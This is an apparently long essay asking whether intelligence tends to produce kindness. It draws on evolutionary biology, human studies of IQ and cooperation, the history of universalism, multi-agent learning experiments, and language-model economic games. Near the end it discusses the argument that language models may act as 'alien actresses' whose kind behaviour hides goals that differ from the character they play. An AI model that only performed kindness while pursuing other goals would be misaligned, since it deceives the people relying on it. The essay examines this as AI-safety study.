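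Intelligence may matter more for alliances. Tooby and Cosmides, in *Groups in Mind*, ask why so few animals form coalitions when two fighters can usually beat one. They think coalitions are mentally demanding because members have to work out who will share the risk and the reward. This is easier among close kin but otherwise takes a sophisticated brain, which is why strong coalitions that extend beyond close relatives are most notable in chimpanzees, dolphins and humans.

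They argue that war selected strongly for these abilities. If fighting was common among our ancestors, a man's survival often depended on allies who would take risks for him. In some small-scale societies, a third of men die violently, though some anthropologists dispute how well these societies represent our ancestors.

Tooby and Cosmides call the weight a person gives to somebody else's welfare, relative to his own, a welfare trade-off ratio. If the ratio is 0.5, he will give up 5 units of benefit when the other person gains more than 10. They see anger as a way to bargain for a higher ratio, by threatening to harm the other person or to stop helping him. People who can do neither have little to bargain with, so the theory explains concern for useful friends and respect for dangerous rivals, but not concern for anyone as helpless as an injured hedgehog. It also predicts hatred of outsiders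 whose existence seems to harm the group more than it helps. Cleverer animals may form larger alliances and still use them as chimpanzees do.

### Relatives and neighbours

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that family feeling spread to everyone partly because our ancestors couldn't track kinship precisely, but humans do detect their relatives. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) asked more than 600 people how often they did favours for a brother or sister and whether they would give them a kidney. Older siblings who had seen their mother caring for the younger one as a baby were more generous and more disgusted by the thought of incest. Younger siblings can't have seen this, and their answers depended on how many years they had lived with the older one.

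People therefore judge kinship by clues, which can be misleading. Lieberman and Thalma Lobel found in 2012 that adults who had grown up in the same children's house on an Israeli kibbutz were more generous to one another the longer they had lived together, though they weren't related. This supports a weaker version of Yudkowsky and Soares's idea, in which our ancestors could tell a brother from a stranger, but a childhood friend could set off some of the feelings they had for a brother.

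They also had plenty of unrelated companions. In the 32 foraging societies that Kim Hill and colleagues (2011) studied, parents, children and siblings made up less than a tenth of a typical band, and most members weren't genetic relatives. If the average relatedness in a band were 0.05, kinship alone would favour helping a random member only when the benefit was more than 20 times the cost. Ancient bands may have been different, but if they were similar, Hamilton's rule can't explain most of the help people gave one another.

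Many of these companions were in-laws, who share an interest in the same children, and people could also gain from returned favours. Burkart and colleagues suggest that the urge to help began in family groups that raised children together and then extended to everyone in the band. They note that in other species that share the care of young, unrelated animals that join a group often help as much as relatives do. Because the people who benefited were still members of the band, this evidence doesn't show why concern should include outsiders. The later spread of universalism probably owes a good deal to culture.

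### Would evolution do it again?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that anyone who thinks evolution tends towards kindness should explain the theory to a quietly competent evolutionary biologist and listen to the reply. The reply might depend on the biologist, because biologists have disagreed about how much chance shapes evolution. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Stephen Jay Gould argued that if the history of life were rerun, chance events would make it turn out quite differently, almost certainly without humans. Simon Conway Morris, whose work on Cambrian fossils Gould had drawn on, disagreed. In *Life's Solution* (2003), he listed hundreds of features that had evolved more than once and concluded that something like human intelligence was close to inevitable.

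Camera-like eyes evolved separately in octopuses and vertebrates, but the elephant's trunk evolved once. We can't tell from a list of features that evolved more than once how many others could have done so but didn't.

Biologists can replay evolution in bacteria. Richard Lenski started twelve identical populations of *E. coli* in 1988 and froze samples as he went. All twelve became better at growing on the sugar he gave them. Only one evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which was in every flask, and it took more than 30,000 generations. When Zachary Blount and colleagues restarted that population from frozen samples, citrate feeding evolved again several times, but only from samples taken after about generation 20,000, because some earlier change had made an extremely unlikely step much more likely.

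Bacteria can't be kind, so the experiment doesn't measure how likely kindness is to evolve, but it does show that a trait's evolution can be contingent at one stage and not at the next. The same could be true of kindness. An animal that never meets its young may be very unlikely to evolve it, while one that already feeds its young, and then needs help to do so, may need only a little further change. The repeated evolution of helpers in birds and mammals is the nearest thing we have to a replay of that later stage, and it supports Conway Morris's view more than Gould's. We have no such replay for kindness to the helpless outside the group.

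Every animal in these comparisons evolved, and nearly all the helpful ones come from lineages in which parents care for their young. In mammals, the hormone oxytocin helps attach mothers to their infants, and Burkart and colleagues think human cooperation built on the same system. Birds evolved parental care separately. We can therefore learn from these comparisons which species with parental care are likely to become helpful to others, but very little about a mind that had no parents and will never have young.

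## Are more intelligent people and societies kinder?

Humans vary in intelligence, and researchers can test them in large numbers. If intelligence tends to make minds kind, more intelligent people should on average care more about others, and societies should widen their concern as their members learn to reason better.

### Cooperation between clever people

In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2016; journal version 2019), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos gave university students a reasoning test and later had them play repeated games for money. The researchers separated high scorers from low scorers, without telling the students the basis for the split, and students played only within their own group. One game was a prisoner's dilemma in which each player earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both cheated. If only one cheated, that player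 earned 50 and the other earned 12. After each round there was a 75 percent chance of another.

The high-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated about equally at first. Cooperation then rose to between 80 and 90 percent in the high-scoring groups but stayed at about 40 percent in the low-scoring ones. Much of the gap came from low-scoring players who cheated just after both sides had cooperated. Cheating gained them 2 points immediately but usually lost them more later. High-scoring players were, if anything, more likely to punish a cheat.

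This looks like better strategy rather than kindness. When the researchers cut the chance of another round to 50 percent, both groups cooperated little, apart from one unusual session. Cooperation could still have lasted in theory, because with these payoffs it needs only an 8 percent chance of another round, but starting to cooperate had become riskier. Suppose a player thinks her partner will either cooperate until cheated or always cheat. In the longer game, she can expect to earn more by starting with cooperation if she thinks the first possibility has more than a 16 percent chance. In the shorter game, that chance must be more than 38 percent. If intelligence had made players care more about their partners, the high-scoring groups should have cooperated more than the low-scoring groups in the shorter game too.

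The two groups also didn't differ significantly in how strongly they agreed that they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice. Agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust, had nearly the opposite effect to intelligence. Proto and colleagues found that agreeable people cooperated more at first, but the difference soon faded.

*Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) pooled repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments that American universities ran between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more often for every 100-point increase in their university's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test. However, repeated games reward patience, and universities differ in much besides test scores.

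More intelligent people may cooperate less when they know how intelligent their partners are. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players in a prisoner's dilemma about one another's intelligence. Cooperation fell because the more intelligent players had less trust in less able partners.

### Giving when nobody can repay

In a dictator game, one player receives some money and can give part of it to a stranger, who has no say. Since the giver gets nothing back, the game comes closer to measuring kindness. *Social Preferences and Cognitive Reflection* cites two studies in which people who did better on cognitive tests gave less, and one in which school test scores made no difference. In a prisoner's dilemma with only one round, more intelligent people cheated more often (*Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's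 dilemma game*).

Stephen Burks and colleagues (2009) used a single round of a trust game, in which one player can send money and the other can return some of it. As Proto and colleagues describe the results, more intelligent people sent more. When deciding how much to return, they gave more to partners who had trusted them with a lot and less to partners who hadn't. They rewarded trust even though there was no next round.

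The largest study of giving outside the laboratory offers more support for the idea that intelligent people are kinder. Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025) describes Swedish data on 1.2 million people. Those who scored one standard deviation higher in intelligence, or about 15 IQ points, were 40 percent more likely to give to charity. If 10 percent of people with average scores gave, we would expect about 14 percent of those one standard deviation higher to give. The link persisted after the researchers accounted for income, education and social background.

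More intelligent Swedes were also 31 percent more likely to vote and 14 percent more likely to own an environmentally friendly car. Intelligence may therefore make people better at following public affairs and doing what their society approves of, whether or not it also makes them care more. Clearer Thinking, which publishes psychological research and online tests, found almost no correlation between IQ and the amount people said they gave (0.01) or the time they said they volunteered (−0.06). It acknowledges that this contradicts most other findings.

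Studies of callous traits have found little or no link with intelligence. Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues (2013) combined 48 samples and found no consistent link between intelligence and psychopathy, narcissism or Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). In a later meta-analysis, Olga Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues (2019) found a correlation of about −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy, which means intelligence accounts for about half of 1 percent of the variation in psychopathy between people.

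Even a strong correlation between intelligence and kindness in humans would be weak evidence about other minds. Faster cars often have better brakes because the people who build them fit better brakes, not because a more powerful engine produces them. Everyone in these studies had a human brain, and nearly all had human carers and a human culture. Intelligence might make people better at acting on concern they got from those sources. *Higher intelligence correlates with greater cooperation*, a forum post about Jones's result, makes the similar point that AIs and intelligent aliens don't have our motivations. A weak correlation in humans would also be poor evidence that a much more intelligent mind would be unkind.

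### Do ethics professors behave better?

General intelligence may be the wrong thing to measure. Rationalists think people come to care about others by reasoning about what matters, which professional ethicists do for a living. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) summarises a series of studies that compared ethicists with other philosophers and, in several cases, with professors in other fields.

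Some measures were direct observations. The researchers sent professors emails that seemed to come from undergraduates. Ethicists answered 62 percent, other philosophers 59 percent, and other professors 58 percent. Of the relatively obscure ethics books off the shelf at leading libraries, 8.5 percent were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7 percent of other philosophy books. Audiences in ethics sessions at conferences left behind about as many cups as other audiences.

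Schwitzgebel and Rust then combined 17 measures, including voting, donating blood and phoning one's mother. Ethicists did the wrong thing 20.8 percent of the time and other philosophers 21.1 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from ethicists doing 1.5 percentage points better to 0.8 points worse.

The professors differed much more in what they said about right and wrong. Sixty percent of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45 percent of other philosophers and 19 percent of professors in other fields. But 37 percent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, as had 33 percent of the other philosophers and 45 percent of the rest. Some ethicists may have acted on their views, since 27 percent said they never ate it, compared with 20 percent of the other philosophers and 14 percent of the rest.

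Many of these tests involve small courtesies, and some rely on the professors' own reports. The comparison groups were also educated people who presumably think about ethics sometimes. Even so, the results have held up fairly well. In *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, Schoenegger and Wagner (2019) surveyed 417 professors in German-speaking countries and found ethicists no better on most issues. The exception was vegetarianism, on which ethicists held stricter views and reported acting on them.

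Schwitzgebel has suggested that most people aim to be about as good as those around them. If so, an ethicist who becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong may keep eating it as long as her colleagues do.

### A class on the ethics of meat

In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) tried to find out what an argument does to someone who hears it for the first time, which the studies of professors can't show. They divided 1,332 students at a Californian university into two groups. One read and discussed an article against eating meat. The other read an article by Singer arguing that people should give money to charity instead of buying luxuries. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change in what the students ate, while Cokelet and Singer expected a substantial one.

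The researchers obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the group that had discussed meat and stayed at 52 percent in the other group. In a later questionnaire, 43 percent of the first group and 29 percent of the second agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical.

All the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, and students could watch a video with footage from factory farms. Either might have influenced the students more than the argument did. A follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), therefore used teaching assistants with various diets and showed the video to only half of the classes. Among 113 students with receipts, the share of all purchases that contained meat fell from 30 to 23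 percent, while it didn't change among 226 students who hadn't taken the classes. The video had no detectable effect on the students' opinions but may have affected what they bought.

So an hour of reading and discussion can change behaviour a little, but the change may not last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also describe a study in which Andrew Jalil and colleagues taught economics students about meat's effects on health and the climate. The share of the students' purchases that contained meat fell from about 58 to 54 percent, then returned to roughly the old level by the end of the year.

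*Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem* combines 41 trials of many kinds and finds an average effect of 0.07 standard deviations, which means the typical person in a treated group would eat less meat than about 53 percent of an untreated group. Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, criticises the analysis for excluding small studies and for guesswork in calculating effects, so the figure is uncertain.

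The students read an argument that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering of farmed animals. It can persuade someone who already thinks suffering matters but hasn't connected that belief with eating meat. The experiments therefore support the view that reasoning extends concern people already have, but they don't show that reasoning can create it.

### Has better reasoning widened moral concern?

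In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Steven Pinker argues that violence has declined over history, partly because people's reasoning has improved. He borrows Singer's image of reason as an escalator. His evidence includes Jones's finding about cooperation and the Flynn effect, the rise of about three IQ points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century. James Flynn, who documented the rise, thought people had become more used to abstract and hypothetical questions.

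Flynn gave an example of how hypothetical thinking could affect morality. He asked older people who defended racial discrimination how they would feel if they woke up black. They told him it was a stupid question, since nobody had ever woken up black. Someone who won't consider a hypothetical case can't use it to see that he would object to his own rule if it applied to him. Pinker suggests that as more people learned to think hypothetically, they found it harder to justify cruelty to outsiders, and that this contributed to the civil rights, women's rights and animal rights movements.

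The rise in IQ scores and the decline in violence match only loosely in time. Britain abolished its slave trade a century before IQ tests existed, and Pinker attributes the reforms of that period mainly to printing and reading, which let people imagine the lives of others. IQ scores were already rising in the first half of the twentieth century, when two world wars and several genocides killed tens of millions of people. Pinker replies that a trend can include terrible exceptions. The statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb (2016) counter that the largest wars are so rare and deadly that several decades without one are weak evidence of a trend.

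Countries also became richer, more democratic and better educated as their scores rose. We can't separate these causes from a few centuries of shared history. Pinker's account is plausible, but it begins with people who didn't want to suffer cruelty themselves and already felt some concern for others.

### Christianity and the end of slavery

In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares give religion a larger role. Christians believed that God made all human beings and that everyone was equal in the eyes of Heaven. They also felt obliged to convert distant peoples, so a doctrine of concern for foreigners helped the religion spread. Yudkowsky and Soares would like to think that humanity could have come to oppose slavery without this stage, but they say history doesn't seem to have happened that way. They add that nobody knows whether a society can stay universalist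 for a century or two without a universalist religion that people deeply believe in.

Christians led the British campaign against the slave trade. Nine of the twelve men who founded the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade in 1787 were Quakers, and William Wilberforce, who argued the case in Parliament, was an evangelical Anglican. The campaign's best-known image showed a kneeling slave with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?"

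But Christians had lived with slavery for some 1,700 years before that. In the eighteenth century a missionary society of the Church of England owned a sugar plantation in Barbados and for a time branded its slaves. The Southern Baptists split from other American Baptists in 1845 because they wanted to let slaveholders serve as missionaries. Christian universalism was not enough by itself to end slavery, so something else must explain why it had this effect in the late eighteenth century.

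Christian belief may not have been necessary for abolition either. In 1791 slaves in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, began a revolt that forced French officials to free them. In 1794, soon after a campaign against Christianity in France, the revolutionary government in Paris extended abolition to all French colonies, using the language of the rights of man. Napoleon restored slavery in 1802. However, the revolutionaries had grown up in a Christian culture, so Yudkowsky and Soares could say that they had inherited the doctrine without believing in the religion.

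In AD 9, the Chinese emperor Wang Mang banned the buying and selling of slaves. He complained that traders penned people up in markets like cattle, and he quoted a Confucian text that calls human beings the noblest of Heaven and Earth's creatures. He couldn't enforce the ban and withdrew it three years later.

### Universalism without Christianity

Several philosophers and religious teachers reached some form of universalism centuries before Christianity began. In China in the fifth century BCE, Mozi taught impartial care, which means regarding other people's families and states as one regards one's own. His followers asked their critics to imagine a man leaving for war who must entrust his family to someone. They argued that even if the man mocked impartial care in public, he would choose a friend who cared about everyone over one who cared only about his own relatives. Mozi also argued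 that Heaven cares for all people, since it feeds all of them and accepts their offerings.

Buddhists went further and included animals. In one early text, they asked readers to feel towards all living beings as a mother feels towards her only child. The Stoics, whose school began in Athens around 300 BCE, thought that all human beings share in reason and so belong to one community. The Stoic Hierocles later pictured a person's relationships as concentric circles, with the person's own mind at the centre and the whole human race in the outermost circle, and advised people to keep drawing the outer circles inwards.

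These doctrines were not all independent of Christianity or of one another. In the Acts of the Apostles, Paul tells the Athenians that God made all nations from one ancestor, and he quotes a line by a Greek poet close to the Stoics saying that we are God's offspring. Greeks and Indians were in contact from Alexander's campaigns onwards, though Buddhism had begun earlier. Mozi had no known contact with either tradition. The doctrines therefore had two or three fairly separate origins, all in large Eurasian societies that were at least partly literate. Nicolas Baumard and colleagues (2015) argued that rising affluence explains why new moral religions and philosophies appeared there at about the same time. If they are right, such ideas may be likely to appear wherever humans become rich enough.

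The doctrines changed practice much less than their wording might suggest.

- Mohists, as Mozi's followers are called, helped small states to defend besieged cities. Their school faded after the Qin unified China in 221 BCE, and Confucians, who thought people owed more to their own parents, became far more influential.
- The Indian emperor Ashoka publicly regretted a conquest in which, by his own count, 100,000 people died. He provided medical care for people and animals and protected many species from slaughter. But he kept the conquered territory and asked people to treat slaves properly instead of freeing them. Buddhist monasteries in several countries later owned slaves.
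- Seneca told Romans that their slaves were fellow human beings, and kept his own. Roman law eventually restrained the cruellest masters but left slavery in place.

The strongest version of Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, that universalism itself needed Christianity, therefore looks false. They may still be right that the idea needed unusual circumstances to become a mass movement that ended slavery. All these thinkers were also human, with parents and a capacity for sympathy. The Buddhist text and Hierocles both ask readers to extend feelings they already have for their families, which a mind without such feelings couldn't do.

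Nobody can yet say how well universalism lasts without religion. Ruberto's *Divine Prosociality* (2024) combined 39 dictator-game experiments and found that believers tended to be more generous. But Sweden is among the world's least religious countries, and for many years it gave about 1 percent of its national income in foreign aid. Sweden was devoutly Lutheran not long ago, so its generosity may come from inherited values.

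### Educated killers and factory farms

In January 1942, fifteen officials met at Wannsee, a suburb of Berlin, to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. Eight of them had doctorates. After the war, the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave an IQ test to 21 of the Nazi leaders on trial at Nuremberg. Their average score was 128, which is higher than the scores of about 97 percent of people.

These men show that neither intelligence nor education prevents atrocity. But people who rise to the top of a modern state tend to be clever and educated whatever its policies, so we can't infer from them that intelligence encourages cruelty. A more informative question is whether moral expertise made Germans less likely to support the regime. Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that ethicists in 1930s Germany were no less likely than other professors to join the Nazi party.

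Factory farming is a closer test of kindness as we have defined it, because animals can neither repay nor retaliate. The world now produces more than ten times as much chicken meat as it did in 1961. Over the same period, IQ scores rose in many countries and biologists learned a great deal about what animals can feel. Schwitzgebel and colleagues cite an estimate that if Americans ate just 3 percent less meat, farmers would raise and kill 256 million fewer land animals a year, 98 percent of them in factory farms. Most people care less about these animals than about cheap meat, and richer societies can afford more of it.

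People sometimes behave better as voters than as shoppers. In 2018 nearly 63 percent of California's voters backed a law that requires more space for egg-laying hens, breeding pigs and veal calves. *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem* notes that people will support bans on practices whose products they happily eat. A shopper who buys more expensive eggs pays extra and changes the lives of very few hens, but a voter helps to change the lives of millions and knows that everyone else will pay too.

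## What artificial agents show

Researchers can build artificial agents that have no parents, young or evolutionary past, and use them to test claims that they can't test in humans or other animals. Two kinds of agent provide very different evidence. Some start with random settings and learn only from a numerical reward, so any kindness they developed would have to come from learning itself or from interacting with other agents. Language models start from human writing, and their developers then train them to be helpful, so a considerate language model may simply have copied us.

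### Apples and wolves

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, put pairs of agents into two simple video games. In Gathering, each agent earns a point for every apple it collects. Agents can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice disappears for a while. Hitting a rival earns no points, but removing it leaves the shooter alone with the apples. The agents trained for 40 million steps. They fired little where apples grew back quickly and often where apples were scarce. When learning changed how often they fired, they nearly always fired more.

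In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey, and a capture earns more if both are nearby. The agents learned to hunt together when this bonus was large. Some wolves found each other first, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

The researchers also varied the size of the agents' neural networks, a rough measure of ability. Agents with larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone. In each game, the more capable agents got better at whichever profitable behaviour was harder to learn, so greater ability didn't make them more cooperative in general.

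Patience didn't make the agents more cooperative either. Those that gave more weight to future rewards cheated more in both games. The two traders stay honest if they care enough about later rounds, because cheating loses them future business. In Gathering, however, an agent that removes its rival gains future apples. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) derives conditions under which self-interested learners come to cooperate, one of which is that they value the future more than the immediate temptation. Patience therefore favours cooperation only when cheating harms the cheater later.

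### Guilt, envy and anticipating a rival

Since ordinary learners often failed to cooperate, researchers began to give them social motives. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) tested groups of five agents in two games about collecting apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, which earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so a group that picks a patch bare destroys it. Agents rewarded only for the apples they collected themselves did badly in both games.

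The researchers then made some agents dislike unequal results. In simplified form, such an agent tries to maximise

own reward − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which it is ahead).

The researchers compare α to envy and β to guilt, and got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose an agent has 10 apples and the other four have 14 each. With α = 5, its score is 10 − 5 × 4 = −10. If it has 14 and they have 10 each, guilt lowers its score only from 14 to 13.8.

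Guilt helped in Cleanup, provided enough agents had it. In Harvest, envy worked better. One envious agent among five was enough to preserve the orchard, because it used a beam to fine those who took too much. But such an agent would gain nothing by helping a creature poorer than itself, so even a social motive that produces cooperation needn't be kind.

Other researchers got cooperation without adding any social motive. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma. An ordinary learner treats its partner as fixed. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' settings, the first agent adjusts θ₁ to increase its own expected reward, V₁(θ₁, θ₂). Two learners of this kind usually ended up cheating each other. The researchers' new agents took account of the partner's next learning step, Δθ₂, and tried to increase

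V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂).

An agent like this takes into account that punishing cheating now will teach its partner to cheat less. Two such agents learned to play tit for tat. Foerster and colleagues describe the agents in a related task as learning to cooperate "out of self-interest."

The researchers had to write that foresight into the learning rule. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) did not need to in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents used sequence models, the same general type of system as language models, but were not trained on human text. Each agent played matches of 100 rounds, half against another learner and half against a simple program with randomly chosen habits. Nobody told the agent which kind of partner it had, so it had to work this out from the partner's moves and adapt during the match.

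These agents came to cooperate. To find out why, the researchers froze an agent that had learned to adapt and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, taking more than its share by exploiting the other's readiness to adapt. When two extortioners trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperating until both did. Agents went back to cheating if they trained only against another learner, or if the researchers told them who their partner was. Weis and colleagues therefore show that an ability to read partners can lead to cooperation with the right partners, but their agents got there by trying to exploit one another. Nothing in the experiment would have led them to help a partner that could not act.

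### Pulling a lever for somebody else

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, October 2026) reports a test that comes closer to kindness. It uses a game called Escape Room, in which a door opens only if enough agents pull a lever at the same time. With five agents, three must pull, and each of those three loses one point. The two at the door get 10 points each, so the best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. Ordinary learners earned nothing because they never learned to pull the lever, which benefits only other agents.

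The researchers gave other agents two additions. First, each agent learned to predict its own rewards and applied those predictions to what it saw others doing, so an agent that had once earned 10 points at the door could recognise that another agent there was doing well. Second, the researchers chose a preference that made each agent value the other's success. With both additions, the best agents reached 17.

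This resembles Millidge's account of empathy, in which a mind uses its model of its own rewards to judge what happens to others. But here the researchers deliberately applied the model to others and added the motive separately. The ordinary learners developed neither, although they were around the same agents. This slightly supports Byrnes's view that caring needs its own mechanism, but it isn't a proper test because the ordinary learners had no separate reward model whose predictions could have extended to others.

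Mohamed and colleagues also recorded how the agents divided the work and the rewards. In a version of the river-cleaning game, one group of agents wanted the others' average reward to rise and could see the true rewards. This group produced the most apples, about 1,530, but its poorest member got none, and its two poorest members did 96 percent of the cleaning. Agents that disliked inequality and estimated one another's rewards shared the apples and the work almost equally, and produced only about 12 percent less. A mind can therefore want others to do well on average and still leave nearly all the work to a few of them, even when one of those few gets nothing.

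An agent that judges others by its own rewards may also misunderstand what they want. The researchers made apples worth twice as much to two agents in a group of five, but the other three still valued those agents' apples only as much as their own. The group kept cooperating, but the two agents that valued apples more didn't get a larger share, even when the others could see their true rewards. We defined kindness as caring that others get what *they* want, and this method can't represent that when tastes differ.

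*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) also builds social motives into its agents by hand. Altruistic preferences led the agents to contribute to the public good, and fairness preferences encouraged mutual contribution.

### Feeding a partner that cannot repay

In all these games, the agents who benefit can act, and some could return the favour. Yoshida and Man (2025) removed that possibility in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*. Their simplest simulation has two animals, each either fed or hungry. At every step, a fed animal has a 10 percent chance of becoming hungry. One animal controls the food and can eat it or pass it to the other, which cannot act.

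The researchers compared four versions of the animal with the food. One tried only to keep itself fed, and rarely shared. A second could also see whether its partner was hungry, and it rarely shared either. In the third version, half of the partner's discomfort was added to the animal's own:

total discomfort = own discomfort + 0.5 × partner's discomfort.

This animal shared often enough to keep both alive for long periods. Because it couldn't see when its partner was hungry, it passed far more food than the partner needed. The fourth version could both see its partner's state and share the partner's discomfort, and it learned to pass food mainly when the partner was hungry. Each version was trained 20 times, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

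*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) reports a similar result with an agent that plans ahead. Access to the partner's state changed nothing by itself. Once the partner's distress affected the agent's own condition strongly enough, the agent fetched food and carried it to the partner. It stopped helping when Sanyal cut the connection or linked the agent to the wrong partner's state. Even with the connection, the agent didn't always rescue its partner when both used up energy faster, which fits Christiano's point that slight concern may not be enough when helping requires a large sacrifice.

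These agents do more than cooperate, since they help a partner that has nothing to offer them, but it is less clear that they help for the partner's sake. The agent is reducing its own discomfort, like a rat that frees its companion to end its own distress. One test would be to give the agent an easy way to stop sensing its partner. If it helped only to relieve its discomfort, it would take that option, whereas if it cared about its partner, it would keep passing food. Sanyal does not claim that his agent has empathy or altruism.

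The researchers built the concern for others into these agents, which is the important point for the dispute about convergence. No agent in these experiments that started with only its own reward came to care about another for its own sake. That counts modestly against the idea that reward and the company of other agents are enough to produce such concern. The agents were far less intelligent than a crow, and most were in simulated worlds with little to do except collect apples. Researchers also usually measured what a group produced and seldom checked whether its members would help an agent that was useless to them, so they could have missed some weak concern.

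### Why a kind chatbot is evidence of inheritance

Developers train a language model in two main stages. First, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous amount of human writing, including condolence letters and advice columns as well as threats and propaganda. Developers then reward it for answers that people, or another model following written principles, judge helpful and considerate. A model that comforts a grieving user is doing what both stages trained it to do.

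Kind behavior in language models isn't evidence that intelligence converges on kindness. Suppose intelligent aliens who felt nothing for strangers had written as much text as humans have, and their engineers trained a similar model on it and rewarded answers the aliens liked. If intelligence tended to produce kindness, this model should become kind too. We can't test this, but nothing about learning to predict words suggests that the model would become kind. It would presumably learn to sound like its authors.

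Inheritance could still make AI safe, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it will, partly because gradient descent works so differently from natural selection. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that natural selection could add only a handful of bits of information to hominid genes in each generation. For every batch of text, gradient descent calculates how a small change in each of billions of parameters would have affected the model's predictions. They estimate that it can learn much more from a thousand batches than natural selection can add to the genes in a thousand generations. They therefore think a model needs the shortcut of real friendliness less than our ancestors did.

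Yudkowsky and Soares compare a language model to a prisoner in a box who has to predict conversations between two creatures that resemble jellyfish more than they resemble the prisoner. After trillions of examples, the prisoner might predict friendly remarks very well without becoming friendly. They also guess that the models of 2024 consisted largely of shallow patterns. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each with about four sequential steps, so it can take only about 500 steps before producing each word or piece of a word. If a model's kindness is a collection of shallow habits, that kindness might fail in situations unlike any in the model's training. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that newer models seem less shallow, and that models which write out their reasoning can take many more steps.

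Christiano sees no reason why the limits of a genome should lead to kindness if the limits of training don't. Evolution and training both produce imperfect minds, and nobody has shown that only evolution's imperfections lead to kindness. He also thinks imitating kind people might make an AI slightly kind. Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment on the forum LessWrong, thinks that a model trained on human text picks up human motives. He adds that these include selfish and hostile ones, so developers have to bring out the good ones.

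We think the prisoner in the box differs from a language model in an important way, because he has goals unrelated to the conversations he predicts. A language model acts by producing the same sort of text it learned to predict. If it always continues as a kind character would, its actions will be kind even if nothing inside it resembles human sympathy. Yudkowsky and Soares call such models "alien actresses", and an actress can stop playing a kind character when the performance ends. The disagreement is largely about whether a model has goals apart from the characters it plays, or would develop them as its developers train it to achieve difficult things. Experiments can tell us a little about how easily a model drops the kind character.

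### Do models become less generous when they reason?

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested language models in economic games played for points. The models included an ordinary model from each of four developers and, from the same developer, either a reasoning model or a reasoning mode, which works through a problem at length before answering. In the public goods game, four players each start with 100 points and either keep them or put them into a common pot, which is doubled and divided equally among all four. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can give its partner 100 points, which are doubled before the partner receives them. In the dictator game, a player can give away any share of 100 points. Each model played each game 100 times.

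| Model | Average share given in the dictator game | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to the common pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
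| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 32% | 96% | 93% |

In another test, GPT-4o's contributions fell from 96 to 33 percent when it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first. Asking it to reflect on its answer and respond again had a similar effect. These results are some evidence against the idea that reasoning leads a mind to care about others.

But the games can't detect slight kindness. A player who contributes 100 points to the pot gets 50 back and gives the other three players 150 between them. If it values each of their points at a fraction *w* of its own, it should contribute only when 150*w* is more than 50, which means *w* is more than a third. An agent that cared about strangers a fifth as much as about itself would therefore keep its points. In the dictator game, where nobody can repay a gift, every reasoning model still gave away more than a quarter on average. The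 legal scholar Christoph Engel (2011) found that people give about 28 percent in such experiments, roughly the same as DeepSeek-R1, the least generous model in the table.

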